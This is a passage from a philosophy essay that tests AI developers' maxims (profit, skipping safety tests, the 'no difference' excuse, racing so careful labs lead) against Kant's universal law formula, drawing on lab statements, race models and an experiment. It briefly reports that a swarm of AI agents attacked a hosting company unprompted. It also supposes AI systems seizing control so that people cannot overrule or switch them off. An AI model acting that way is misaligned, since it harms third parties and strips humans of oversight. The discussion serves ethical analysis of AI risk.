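The profit maxim faces a stronger objection if universal practice leads to disaster. Suppose that if everyone able to advance AI capabilities did so at full speed, the result would certainly be a catastrophe that killed everybody, including the developers. This is a large assumption, and a catastrophe that is only possible raises different questions.

Korsgaard held that wanting something includes wanting to be secure in possessing it. This fits profit well, because people want money mostly for what they can do with it later, and they can't use it if they are dead. A developer who wills the profit maxim as a universal law wills both his own profit and a world in which he will lose it.

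The profit maxim fails even on the criterion of universal failure, which Parfit thinks condemns hardly any important maxims. He argues that even a maxim of killing, injuring and coercing people whenever it would benefit oneself passes, because some people would still benefit if everyone did it. A blog post, *Parfit and Kant on Universal Law (II)* (2012), calls this suggestion bizarre, saying that everyone would be constantly on guard and would end up establishing conditions that prevented such harm. The AI case does not depend on who is right, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave no successful developers.

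However, the verdict depends on when the catastrophe comes. If it is twenty years away, a founder who sells his shares next year and spends the money on houses and travel may get everything he wanted. So may an investor who is already eighty. Like someone who kills for a piece of fruit and eats it on the spot, these people want something they can have before the danger arrives. A founder who wants to build a fortune for his grandchildren would fail the test, while one who wants a few luxurious years would pass. Korsgaard can fairly say that most people want money to last, but a test that is easier on the more short-sighted person leaves out something important about what he is doing.

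The argument also requires that the danger come from the combined effect of many developers. If a single company would cause the catastrophe on its own, its founder defeats his purpose even if nobody imitates him, and we can call him foolish without universalizing his maxim. Korsgaard distinguishes this kind of failure from a contradiction in the universalized maxim. Universalizing matters when each company's progress helps the others or pushes them to hurry, so that together they reach a dangerous level of capability that none would have reached alone.

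One of Parfit's examples casts doubt on whether extinction in the universalized world shows that a maxim is wrong. A person decides not to have children so that she has more time and energy to work for humanity's future. If everyone did this, humanity would have no future, so her purpose would fail. Yet she does nothing wrong, and Parfit concludes that the criterion is mistaken.

A Kantian could reply that she has left a condition out of her maxim. She remains childless because many other people are having children, and she might reconsider if they stopped. A developer could add a similar condition, that he will advance capabilities at full speed only while few others do, but his rivals are already doing it, so the condition isn't met. I think this is a good reply, though it depends on her actually being willing to reconsider.

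### Skipping precautions to get ahead

The maxim may be narrower: "To gain an edge, I will skip precautions that my rivals take." If testing a new system for dangerous abilities takes three months, a company that skips the tests can release it three months before an equally capable rival. If every company skips them, they all save three months and nobody gains an edge. The maxim therefore fails the first test on the practical reading, whether or not a catastrophe ever happens.

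This is the kind of wrongdoing Korsgaard thinks the test handles best. The company's haste gives it an advantage only because its rivals are careful, just as the borrower's lie works only because other people are honest. Since the maxim fails the first test, the duty not to act on it is perfect and holds for everyone, even when the advantage is large.

But harmless attempts to get ahead can also fail when everyone makes them. A company that opens on Saturdays to gain an edge loses it once every company does the same. Kaplan's careerist suggests a way to distinguish this case from skipping safety tests. One company's staff may use their Saturdays better than another's, so a company can still get ahead by being good at its work. Skipping a test takes no skill, so a company that relies on it to stay ahead has to skip more and more until no precautions remain.

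Parfit grants that the criterion seems to condemn such acts for the right reason, because they exploit other people's conscientious restraint, but he thinks this is misleading. He imagines a German civilian during the Second World War who lies to the police to help Jews escape. The lie works because most people do not lie to the police, and if everyone thought such lies permissible, the police would believe nobody. The civilian depends on other people's restraint as much as the borrower does, but she is right to lie. The usual Kantian defense is that the police did wrong first, like the murderer who asks where his victim is hiding. A company that skips tests for profit cannot use that defense.

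But suppose the company skips safety tests only to save money. Everyone can save money this way at once, so the maxim passes the first test, although the danger to people is the same. Parfit gives a similar example about dueling. If everyone fought duels to preserve their honor but always shot to miss, dueling would become a farce and die out, so that maxim fails. The maxim of always shooting to kill passes, although it is clearly worse. To condemn the company, a critic has to return to the argument from catastrophe or look beyond the first test.

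A company could also resolve to skip precautions only as long as its rivals take them. Suppose this maxim is a universal law for two companies, and the first skips its tests while the second carries them out. The first is acting on the maxim, and the second is not violating it, because its rival takes no precautions and the condition for skipping them is not met. Both companies obey the law, and the first still has its edge. The maxim is like that of a train passenger who dodges the fare as long as most others pay.

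The solution for the tennis player was to describe her purpose honestly, as wanting a quiet court, which other players can also have at other hours. An honest description does not help this company, because it wants an advantage over the companies whose caution it relies on, and it cannot want them to have the same advantage over it.

### The engineer whose refusal changes nothing

An engineer who joins an AI company on the no-difference maxim wants the pay and may not care about beating anyone. If everyone in her position does the same, the work is even more certain to go ahead without her. Salaries may fall as more people apply, and some applicants will not be hired, but the same is true of any popular occupation. Those who are hired still get paid, so the maxim passes the test on the practical reading as well as the logical one.

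The question "What if everyone did that?" does not undermine the engineer's excuse that one person makes no difference, though some might expect it to. People often ask it of someone who gives the same excuse for dropping litter or staying home on election day. The critic is probably thinking that if every engineer refused, nobody could do the work, but in that world everyone acts on the opposite maxim. Kant's test requires us to imagine a world in which every engineer joins, and her excuse is just as good there.

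The critic can still say that a world where everybody joins is much worse than one where everybody refuses. That may be true, but it is a comparison of outcomes, which is what Mill thought Kant's method came down to, and it doesn't show a contradiction between her action and her purpose.

The first test can rule out some excuses of this kind. Suppose a fisherman says the fish will die out whether or not he fishes. If every fisherman reasons this way, the fish do die out, which defeats his purpose of catching them. The engineer's purpose depends on her employer's ability to pay her, which does not suffer when other engineers join, so her excuse does not fail in this way.

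Parfit says that overfishing, pollution and overgrazing strongly support Kant's formula. Each act imposes only a trivial burden on any one person, so people who consider only the effects of their own acts may think they are doing nothing wrong. He thinks the formula deals with such cases better than act utilitarianism, the golden rule or ordinary principles about harming others. But he is discussing what a person could rationally will given the burdens that everyone's acts would impose on that person, which is a matter for the second test. The first test concerns only the purpose in the maxim, and the engineer has chosen one that is easy to achieve.

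If we again assume that catastrophe is certain, the engineer would lose her future pay, as the founder would lose his profit. But she receives and spends most of her salary month by month, so the security argument has less force against her. She can also say that the catastrophe would have come without her. This is true of her alone, though it may be false of all the engineers together, and her maxim concerns only what would happen if she stayed away. The maxim would not cover a researcher whom the company could not replace, because the work would not go ahead in the same way without that researcher.

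### Harmless and reckless acts under one maxim

Even where the profit maxim fails, it is not obvious what a company must stop doing. A company might act on the same maxim both when it improves its translation software and when it releases an untested system that can break into hospital computers. If acting on a failed maxim is always wrong, improving the software is wrong too.

Parfit calls this the mixed-maxims objection. His main example is an egoist whose only maxim is to do whatever would be best for himself. The egoist cannot will this as a universal law, because he would suffer from other people's egoism. Kant's formula then implies that he acts wrongly even when he pays his debts or saves a drowning child in the hope of a reward. Another of Parfit's examples is Kant, who held the maxim of never lying but, in Parfit's view, could not have willed that nobody ever lie, even to prevent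 a murder. The formula would then imply that Kant acted wrongly every time he told the truth. Parfit thinks Kant overlooked the difference between a maxim on which we should not always act and one on which we should never act.

To save Kant's formula, Parfit (2017) would drop maxims that are general policies and judge what a person intentionally does, including the effects she intends or foresees. We would then judge each AI system separately, and it would hardly matter whether the company built it for profit. Parfit believes the formula can work without such maxims, provided we also ask what everyone could rationally will.

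Onora O'Neill sometimes suggests that Kant was mainly interested in whether people's maxims are good, and that the rightness of particular actions is secondary. Hoesch and Sticker find this unconvincing because Kant often judges actions, and because we sometimes care first that a person is rescued and only then about the rescuer's maxim. They prefer Thomas Pogge and Sven Nyholm's proposal that an action is permissible if someone could perform it on at least one permissible maxim. On this view, an egoist may pay his debts because an honest person could do the same thing for a good reason.

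We can still criticize the egoist for the way he acts. Suppose he takes some medicine for a cold and nobody else needs it. Hoesch and Sticker point out that he would also have taken it if someone else had needed it to survive, so his maxim is defective even though his action is permissible. Barbara Herman argues similarly that a reformed gangster may feel remorse for the kind of person he was and for crimes he could easily have committed. The same seems true of AI companies. If a founder would have released anything that paid well, it is only by luck that all his products have been harmless.

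The proposal permits a company to improve its translation software, because it could do so on the maxim of earning money by making useful products as long as they endanger nobody. The hospital system can't be defended this way. Founders who hold the profit maxim could keep their companies open, but they would have to add a condition to the maxim. Hoesch and Sticker make a similar point about a man who rescues a child for a reward. He may keep seeking rewards, but he must stop violating other people's rights to get them.

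They use Parfit's version of Kant's formula, which does not separate the two tests, so applying their proposal to the practical reading is my own extension of it. In *Obligatory Actions, Obligatory Maxims*, Kahn (2020) argues that the recent replies to Parfit fail, and draws on Kant's *Metaphysics of Morals* for his own reply. Part of the difficulty is that almost any action might be permissible on some maxim if we describe the maxim cleverly enough.

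### Narrow descriptions and large prizes

Parfit uses that difficulty in his rarity objection. The blog post *Maxims and Morally Relevant Descriptions* (2010) quotes his example of a thief who steals a wallet from a woman in white while she eats strawberries and reads the last page of Spinoza's *Ethics*. If the thief's maxim is to steal in exactly these circumstances, he can will it as a universal law, because those circumstances will almost never recur. A developer could resolve to release an untested model of a particular size on the second Tuesday of October, and almost nothing would change if every developer acted on the same maxim.

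Some Kantians answer that maxims are always very general. Hoesch and Sticker think this creates the opposite problem. To guide action in hard cases, a maxim such as "Keep your promises to friends!" has to hold no matter what. But then nobody could will it as a law, because keeping a promise to a friend might burden someone else too much. Their own rule is that a permissible maxim may mention only morally relevant features of the situation, though it need not mention all of them. This excludes the strawberries and the second Tuesday. Korsgaard could also exclude them on the ground that they are not part of the person's reason for acting, just as a low birth weight is no reason for killing a baby.

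Hoesch and Sticker admit that we cannot tell which features are relevant without some account of what gives people reason to prefer one state of affairs to another. Hegel's complaint that the test presupposes values therefore has some force against their version. Their rule is still useful against developers who describe their work too narrowly. The ability to build the most advanced systems is a relevant feature, and only a few companies have it. Universal practice could still be harmful, because a few companies may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

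Parfit also raises a high-stakes objection in *On What Matters* (2011). Sometimes a person has so much to gain from a wrong act that he could rationally accept everyone else acting the same way. A founder who expected to become the richest person in history might accept a world full of reckless competitors in exchange for his chance at that fortune. If Kant's formula only requires him to weigh his gains against his losses, it would permit almost any act that offered him a large enough gain.

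The practical reading is less exposed to this objection because it does not weigh gains against losses. The founder's maxim fails if universal practice would prevent him from getting or keeping the prize, so if the catastrophe is certain, a larger prize does not help him. If he has a fair chance of avoiding the catastrophe, he can say that his purpose may still succeed, and the size of the prize then gives him a strong motive to take the risk.

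## Racing so that careful developers lead

Some people who build advanced AI say they race because someone more reckless will get there first if they don't, not because they want the prize. This is the careful-lead maxim, whose purpose is for a careful developer to lead and use its lead to proceed safely. Most people would share that purpose, unlike the wish for a private fortune. On the practical reading, the maxim fails if its purpose could not be achieved once everyone with the same belief raced.

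### Who reasons this way

Anthropic is the company most closely associated with this reasoning. Dario Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that its founders left OpenAI to do the work themselves because they did not feel the leadership there was "taking these things seriously". He called the four years that followed almost a side-by-side experiment in two ways of doing things.

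An Anthropic capabilities researcher put the reasoning more bluntly in an online discussion. The researcher does this work believing that, on balance, it reduces existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. But the researcher put the chance that this decision is "a horrible mistake" at around 25 percent, and thought that capabilities work at other AI companies was probably quite bad for the world. On this view, whether the work is right depends on who does it, since the work itself is much the same everywhere.

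In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic had looked for a middle way, but by September he had concluded that the whole industry must improve its models more slowly, because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to.

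Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected at least the crudest form of the careful-lead maxim. He wrote that the "race to the top" he had long advocated means showing that responsible practices are possible, so that competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to copy them. It does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. Universal practice would do little to frustrate a founder who acts on the maxim of setting a good example, because if every company did the same, there would be nobody left to persuade and his purpose would be fulfilled.

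But Amodei admitted that although a company can do more to raise others' standards if it leads, being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic is therefore racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and that this induces others to run both races. The criticism seems fair as far as it goes, since a company that needs the lead to set its example has to race for it. Amodei also still applies the careful-lead maxim to countries. He wrote in November that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and Semafor summarized an earlier essay of his as arguing that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies, but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

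In February 2026, Anthropic built similar reasoning into its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's report *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it dropped that pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A careful company that stops while a reckless one continues may lose its influence and leave the world no safer. But under such a rule, a company's caution depends on its lead, and therefore on what its competitors do.

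### Three purposes behind the same words

A founder who states the careful-lead maxim might want some careful developer to lead, or want to lead himself, or want whoever leads to have time for precautions. The practical reading tests a maxim by its purpose, so it matters which purpose he has.

Suppose a founder only wants some careful developer to lead, whether or not it is his own company. If everyone acted on this maxim, everybody who expected a less careful developer to lead would join the race to prevent it. If they were all as careful as they think they are, a careful developer would win, and the founder should be content even if he finished last. As in Bradley's puzzle about charity, universal practice would leave him with nothing to do but would not defeat his purpose, and he could close his company once careful companies were ahead of him. The maxim passes, provided that careful people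 remain careful while they race.

If a developer wants to lead the race himself, most of those who share his purpose must fail. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that at most one party can win such a race, and that the winner might not be the United States. This gives an American official a good reason to reconsider, but it isn't a contradiction. Everyone can enter a marathon to win, and training hard is still the way to win when everyone else trains hard too.

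A runner wants opponents, but a founder who entered the race to keep reckless people from winning does not need rivals. If he wants his company to lead because it is careful, an equally careful competitor would do just as well, and his purpose is that some careful developer leads. If he would still mind losing to that competitor, he wants money, influence or a place in history, and the careful-lead maxim does not state his reason for acting.

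We would learn more about a developer's purpose from how he behaves when another careful company pulls ahead than from his speeches. Amodei grants in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that is not leading. Mowshowitz uses this concession against him, arguing that a company that can set a good example from second place has less reason to fight for first.

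### Time to be careful

The third purpose matters most for safety. A careful company in front does no more good than a careless one unless its lead is long enough for it to take precautions. If it stops for three months to test a system and its nearest rival doesn't stop, its lead shrinks by three months.

An example with invented numbers shows how universal racing could defeat this purpose. Suppose a dangerous new system requires six months of precautions, and lab A leads a careless rival, lab C, by nine months. All the labs work at the same speed, and a lab makes no other progress while it is taking precautions. If A takes its six months, it finishes still three months ahead of C, so A's racing has achieved what the maxim describes.

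Now a third company, lab B, acts on the same maxim. Its founders consider themselves careful and have doubts about A, so they race to put a careful developer in the lead and get within one month of A. If A stops for six months, B will draw level after one month and be five months ahead by the end. A distrusts B as much as B distrusts A, so it spends one month on precautions and skips the other five. B can't be careful either, because it has no lead to use for precautions. Lab C is no closer than before, but the leader's margin has fallen from nine months to one because both A and B wanted a careful leader with time to spare.

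The table gives this example and two variations, which depend on whether A and B trust each other. "Usable lead" means A's lead over the nearest lab that would not wait for A.

| Invented case | Usable lead | Precautions needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A races, with only C behind | 9 months | 6 months | 3 months to spare |
| A and B both race and distrust each other | 1 month | 6 months | 5 months short |
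| A and B trust each other | 9 months | 6 months | 3 months to spare |
| A and B trust each other, but their race has helped C close to 5 months | 5 months | 6 months | 1 month short |

The real gaps seem to be about this size. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile report on the essay, Amodei wrote in *Part 2* that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. These are a competitor's estimates, and he has an interest in how people see the race. If the estimates are roughly right, an American company that worries only about China may have time for six months of precautions, but one that also worries about American rivals does not.

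Anthropic's recent conduct gives some idea of how much time a careful developer may lose to its competitors. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company postponed training its next model. The delay lasted at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that no safety incident caused it, that dozens of engineers moved from capabilities to safety and related teams, and that smaller-scale research continued. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, quotes his earlier remark that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back a model called Mythos from February to June. In its stock market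 filing, the company warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

Anthropic did accept the disadvantages of delay, which counts in its favor because no rule forced it to delay and its rivals did not stop. But a delay that one company can absorb a few times is different from the six months in the example, and the company's new policy makes a pause depend on having a significant lead. If every developer adopted that policy and none was more than a month or two ahead, the policy would not require anyone to pause, however dangerous the systems became.

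One objection to the example is that it assumes a lab taking precautions makes no other progress, when some safety work may go better alongside capabilities research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, report this as one of the arguments for racing. Researchers can only study how a powerful system misbehaves once somebody has built one, and capable systems can help with the research. Amodei thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of strong ones, whereas he calls today's "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

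However, a careful developer needs a lead only if some precautions take time that a rival could use to get ahead. If none did, the developer could be just as careful in third place, and the maxim of using a lead to proceed safely would make no sense. The example is therefore about precautions that take time. Amodei now accepts that these exist, since he wants to slow capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up, and he estimates that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

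### If the careful labs trusted each other

Lab B defeats the shared purpose because it will not wait for A. If B trusted A, it could stay one month behind while A spent six months on precautions, and C would still be three months away when A finished. B might even lend A engineers, which might shorten the precautions.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. It promised that if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

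This is the careful-lead maxim with an added clause about what to do when another developer is the careful one. In the universalized world, B acts on the clause and A gets its time, so the amended maxim passes. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether another project was value-aligned and safety-conscious, and a company that always judged the leader to fall short could adopt the clause without ever having to act on it.

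Game theory helps explain why honest holders of the maxim should want to wait. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma between two developers. Each gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 points and the other gets nothing. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 points instead of 3. The points show only how each developer ranks the outcomes.

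Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture, partly because racing makes a developer's opponent more likely to race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) instead describe the race between states for superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each side most prefers mutual restraint and races only because it believes the other will.

Both works are about countries, but the distinction also applies to labs A and B. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player gets 4 points for racing while the other holds back. If B's founders want a careful developer to have time, they have no reason to prefer that outcome to holding back while A takes its six months. Two founders who sincerely hold the careful-lead maxim are therefore in a trust dilemma at worst. If B would rather race even when it is sure that A will be careful, its purpose was to lead.

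A and B therefore lack a way to check on each other. Katzke and Futerman propose verification between states, which they think could work because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from ordinary commercial AI. The first step in Amodei's plan is a similar check on companies. Outside evaluators would work inside each developer, with access like that of employees, and check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Anthropic adopted this step on its own and that Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it.

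Trust between A and B is still not always enough, because racing also speeds up labs that neither of them trusts. B's pursuit may push A to release systems earlier, and C may learn from what A and B publish or sell. In the table's last case, this brings C to within five months of A, so even if A and B cooperate perfectly, they have a month less than the precautions require. A and B would have done better not to race each other.

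If C also agreed to pause, nobody would lose ground. A could pause for six months and still be nine months ahead. This is why Amodei says that coordinated pacing would give developers time without sacrificing commercial advantage or America's lead. OpenAI gave a similar reason for wanting common rules. According to the Chinese edition of UA.News, its leaders worried that without them, more careful companies would lose to rivals who ignore the risks. But an agreement among competitors to slow down may look like a cartel, and OpenAI has asked American lawmakers whether one would be legal. If C refuses every agreement, whether A may keep racing depends on what other people's wrongdoing permits.

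### Everyone who believes himself careful

In the example so far, labs A and B really are careful. The maxim does not guarantee this, because nobody can check a developer's carefulness before he adopts the maxim. It applies to any founder who believes his rivals are less careful than he is, so in the universalized world everyone who believes this races.

Nearly every developer is likely to believe it is the careful one. People usually know their own good intentions better than other people's, and a founder sees the tests his own company ran but only the accidents at other companies. When Amodei called for slower progress, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both of them, wrote "Dario is right". All three companies continued to develop more capable systems. Each leader could sincerely hold the maxim of racing so that careful developers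 lead, while regarding the other two as careless.

People who have worked at more than one company do not always confirm a company's view that it is the careful one. The Chinese edition of UA.News reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of plunging into self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. This is one person's opinion, and his former colleagues at Anthropic presumably disagree. But Anthropic's founders made a similar judgment about OpenAI when they left, and they could not know then whether their own employees would later say the same of Anthropic.

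Letting developers judge their own carefulness undermines even the safest of the three purposes. If everyone who feels careful races, the winner may be someone whose confidence was misplaced, whereas a race among only careful developers would be won by a careful one. Scott Alexander's observation about political assassins applies here: far more people believe they forecast brilliantly than really do. The maxim lets overconfident developers race on the same terms as competent ones, and it may even favor them, because a developer who underestimates a danger will spend less time guarding against it.

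The Anthropic researcher's version of the reasoning does somewhat better on Kant's tests. Someone who thinks capabilities work is good at the most careful company and bad elsewhere acts on a maxim like "I will work at whichever developer is most careful". If every researcher did this and they agreed on which developer was most careful, they would all join it. Its lead would grow and it would have more time for precautions, so universal practice would serve the maxim's purpose. If they disagreed, they would join different companies and strengthen rival developers. Universal practice therefore helps only to the extent that researchers share a standard for judging care.

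Critics of Anthropic raise this point about standards. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself and notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race it proposes to slow. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training it postponed, and that the company alone decides when its security work is good enough. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's claim that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. None of this proves that Anthropic is careless, but outsiders, including its competitors, have had to take its carefulness largely on trust, which is lab B's situation.

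A founder could amend the maxim so that he races only if independent evaluators judge him more careful than the developers he would displace. Few companies could then act on it at the same time, and those that failed the assessment could not use it to justify racing. But the founder would have to accept an unfavorable verdict, and if he is convinced of his own good judgment, he may find a reason to distrust the evaluators.

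### Evidence about how racers behave

The example assumed that neither A nor B will slow down when the other is close. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman gave a reason for this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), before Anthropic existed. They modeled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team can go faster by skimping on safety, and the winner's level of safety determines the chance of disaster. They calculated the equilibrium, the set of choices where no team would gain by changing only its own.

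In the model, extra teams can increase the danger, and so can greater enmity, meaning how much a team minds another team's success. At the highest level of enmity, a team regards a rival's safe AI as no better than a disaster. More surprisingly, the danger also grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. The careful-lead maxim fits this model uncomfortably well, since a founder who races because his rivals are reckless has a high level of enmity by definition, and every founder who joins him adds a team. The finding about information suggests that evaluators should report on a rival's precautions and perhaps say little about its progress. These results follow from the model's assumptions, so they don't show whether people would really behave this way.

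In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a simplified race. Every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Unsafe choices also raised a player's own risk of a setback, which could happen only if the player won or tied.

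The researchers set the maximum for this risk at 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, and a player's actual risk rose in proportion to how often they chose Unsafe. Someone in the 60 percent group who chose Unsafe half the time faced a 30 percent risk. The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum would lead people to choose Unsafe less often, and that a person's general attitude to risk would help predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players in the 60 and 90 percent groups chose Unsafe frequently, and about equally often.

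Among the other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, the clearest was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. In the fullest versions of the analysis, an opponent's Unsafe choice nearly doubled the odds of an Unsafe reply in the baseline case. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round were also more likely to do so later. Those who were behind chose it more often and those who were ahead less often, although the effect of being ahead was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another.

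This last result gives the careful-lead maxim some support, since people with a lead seem somewhat more willing to play safe. The other results count against it, because players copied each other's Unsafe choices and winners had generally chosen Unsafe more often than losers. So even a careful player who took the lead would often have done so by being less careful than the opponent.

The evidence is modest. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, which makes chance findings more likely. Participants risked only their own winnings, whereas a dangerous AI system could harm people who never joined the race. They also had no reason to want a careful player to win, and that outcome is the purpose of the careful-lead maxim. The experiment bears on a narrower assumption, that people in a close race find it hard to slow down when their opponents keep racing.

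### Whether a merely empirical failure counts

A defender of the maxim can object that the whole argument depends on facts that could have been different. Leads might have been longer, or precautions quicker, and the idea of racing doesn't itself imply that a careful leader will lose the time it needs. Kant was looking for a contradiction, but this argument seems only to predict a bad outcome.

But Kant's best example, the false promise, also depends on an empirical claim. He predicts that lenders would laugh at the borrower, though a sufficiently trusting lender might hand over the money anyway. If we rejected every argument that relied on such claims, we would have to reject his argument against false promises too, and we could condemn almost nothing on the practical reading.

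The case against the careful-lead maxim is still weaker than the case against the borrower's. The borrower's maxim fails as long as lenders know what everyone does and don't want to lose their money. The careful-lead maxim fails partly because a developer can't, by definition, gain a lead while its rivals gain just as much, and partly because the maxim itself assumes that precautions take time. But its failure also depends on the contingent fact that no racer pulls far ahead. If lab A worked twice as fast as everyone else, universal racing would lengthen its lead every month, and it would have time to take its precautions.

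On Kleingeld's stricter version of the test, which allows only necessary consequences, the careful-lead maxim would probably pass. Korsgaard's version also allows ordinary knowledge of how the world works. Her murderer fails to enjoy his new job because other people want jobs too, which is a contingent fact, like the closeness of the AI race.

One could draw a subtler defense from Kaplan's careerist example, since somebody still leads however many developers race, but the purpose of leading was to gain time for precautions. When A and B are a month apart, neither has six months for precautions, not even the lab in front. The purpose then fails for everybody, which is what even Parfit's strict standard requires.

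The verdict therefore holds only while the leading developers are separated by less time than their precautions require and are unwilling to wait for one another. Amodei's estimates suggest that the first condition may hold among the American companies, and the second is partly up to them. As long as both hold, a founder who races to give a careful developer time for precautions is relying, like the borrower, on a plan that works only if others don't adopt it.

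Because the maxim fails the first test, the founder may not act on it as it stands, however sincere he is. He can keep his concern about reckless developers. He could adopt the purpose of the clause in OpenAI's Charter and resolve to support whichever careful developer is ahead, which everyone could do without defeating that purpose. This would be hardest on lab B, whose founders would have to stop chasing A while they still had a chance of catching it, and accept somebody else's judgment that A was careful enough.

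## What a rational will cannot want as a universal law

Some dangerous people pass Kant's first test because of what they happen to want. An eighty-year-old investor can enjoy his money this year even if universal capabilities research kills everyone a decade later, and the engineer who joins for the pay collects her salary in the meantime. The second test depends instead on what any rational agent must want.

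### Purposes that belong to every will

On Korsgaard's account, a maxim fails the second test if its universal practice would leave a person without the means to a purpose essential to the will, one she has simply because she acts for purposes at all. Korsgaard suggests two such purposes: being generally effective in pursuing one's ends, and being free to adopt new ones.

This explains Kant's verdicts on neglected talents and on refusing help. If nobody developed any abilities, people could accomplish very little, and if nobody helped anybody, they would often fail where a little help would have been enough. Even if Kant's prosperous man does not want help today, he wants to be able to achieve things.

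Korsgaard calls this "just a sketch" and does not settle which purposes are essential or how to prove that they are. This matters because a critic who could add essential purposes at will could condemn any maxim he disliked. Effectiveness seems safe enough to count as essential, because someone who did not care about achieving her ends would only be wishing for them. Freedom to adopt new ends is harder to defend, because a nun who takes lifelong vows deliberately gives up many ends she might later have wanted, and this does not seem irrational.

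Kleingeld objects that Korsgaard added essential purposes to produce the contradiction rather than finding them in Kant. Kleingeld's own account relies on the means that a rational person wills along with her ends. Because people cannot predict what ends they will have in ten years, a rational person wills the general ability to achieve her ends, whatever they turn out to be. Kleingeld regards this as part of willing anything at all, not as a further purpose. It also gives her an answer to the man who would happily go without help if that excused him from giving any. He will set himself ends that he cannot reach alone, so it is irrational for him to reject the means to them by refusing all help.

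Korsgaard says that the means to the essential purposes must become unavailable, not just scarce. A universal race that put millions of people out of work and made a few companies enormously rich might be unjust, but it would not produce a contradiction in the will, because those people could still make plans and carry some of them out. Only a catastrophe that deprives people of agency, the capacity to set ends and act on them, clearly meets her standard.

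### Extinction and loss of control

Suppose that if everyone acted on a maxim, AI systems would certainly either kill everyone or take over every important decision so that people could never again overrule them or switch them off.

A founder who wills the profit maxim as a universal law wills a world in which he is dead or powerless. This is a contradiction even if he wants only a few luxurious years, because the law defeats purposes he has whatever else he wants. The no-difference maxim fails for the same reason. Other people's joining threatens the engineer's ability to act, though not her salary. She can say that the catastrophe would have come without her, but she has to will a law under which everyone in her position joins, and those people make up the whole workforce.

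The second test adds little for the careful-lead maxim. The maxim's purpose includes proceeding safely, so a catastrophe would also defeat that purpose, and the maxim already fails the first test. When the maxim passes the first test because one careful developer is far enough ahead to take its precautions, universal racing would not end in catastrophe.

The investor is the hardest case because he will probably be dead if the catastrophe comes twenty years from now, so he can say that he loses nothing under the law. But people of eighty endow hospitals and plant trees, and they achieve these ends only if somebody is alive afterwards. On Kleingeld's account, the investor wills the means to such ends because he cannot be sure that he will never have them. The argument is weaker for a man with a month to live and no interest in posterity, because he can predict his own ends rather well.

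Kleingeld's treatment of violence shows why this is a contradiction and not only, as Mill would say, a result nobody would like. We can conceive of a law that everyone kills out of hatred, but a person who willed it would will that others kill him whenever they hated him enough, with or without his consent. He also wills the means to his ends, and he can't use any means if he is dead. Kleingeld does not discuss AI, but her argument extends to it. Developers who work for profit need not hate anyone, yet in the universalized world their work kills the founder without his consent. Whether they intended his death affects how much we blame them, but not whether he can will the law.

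### Jonas's objection

In *Technology and Responsibility* (1972), the philosopher Hans Jonas denied that Kant's formula can rule out the end of humanity. He argued that earlier moral theories dealt with people living at the same time and took it for granted that there would always be people, because nobody had the power to end humanity. Modern technology has given us that power, he argued, so people can now have a duty to secure humanity's existence.

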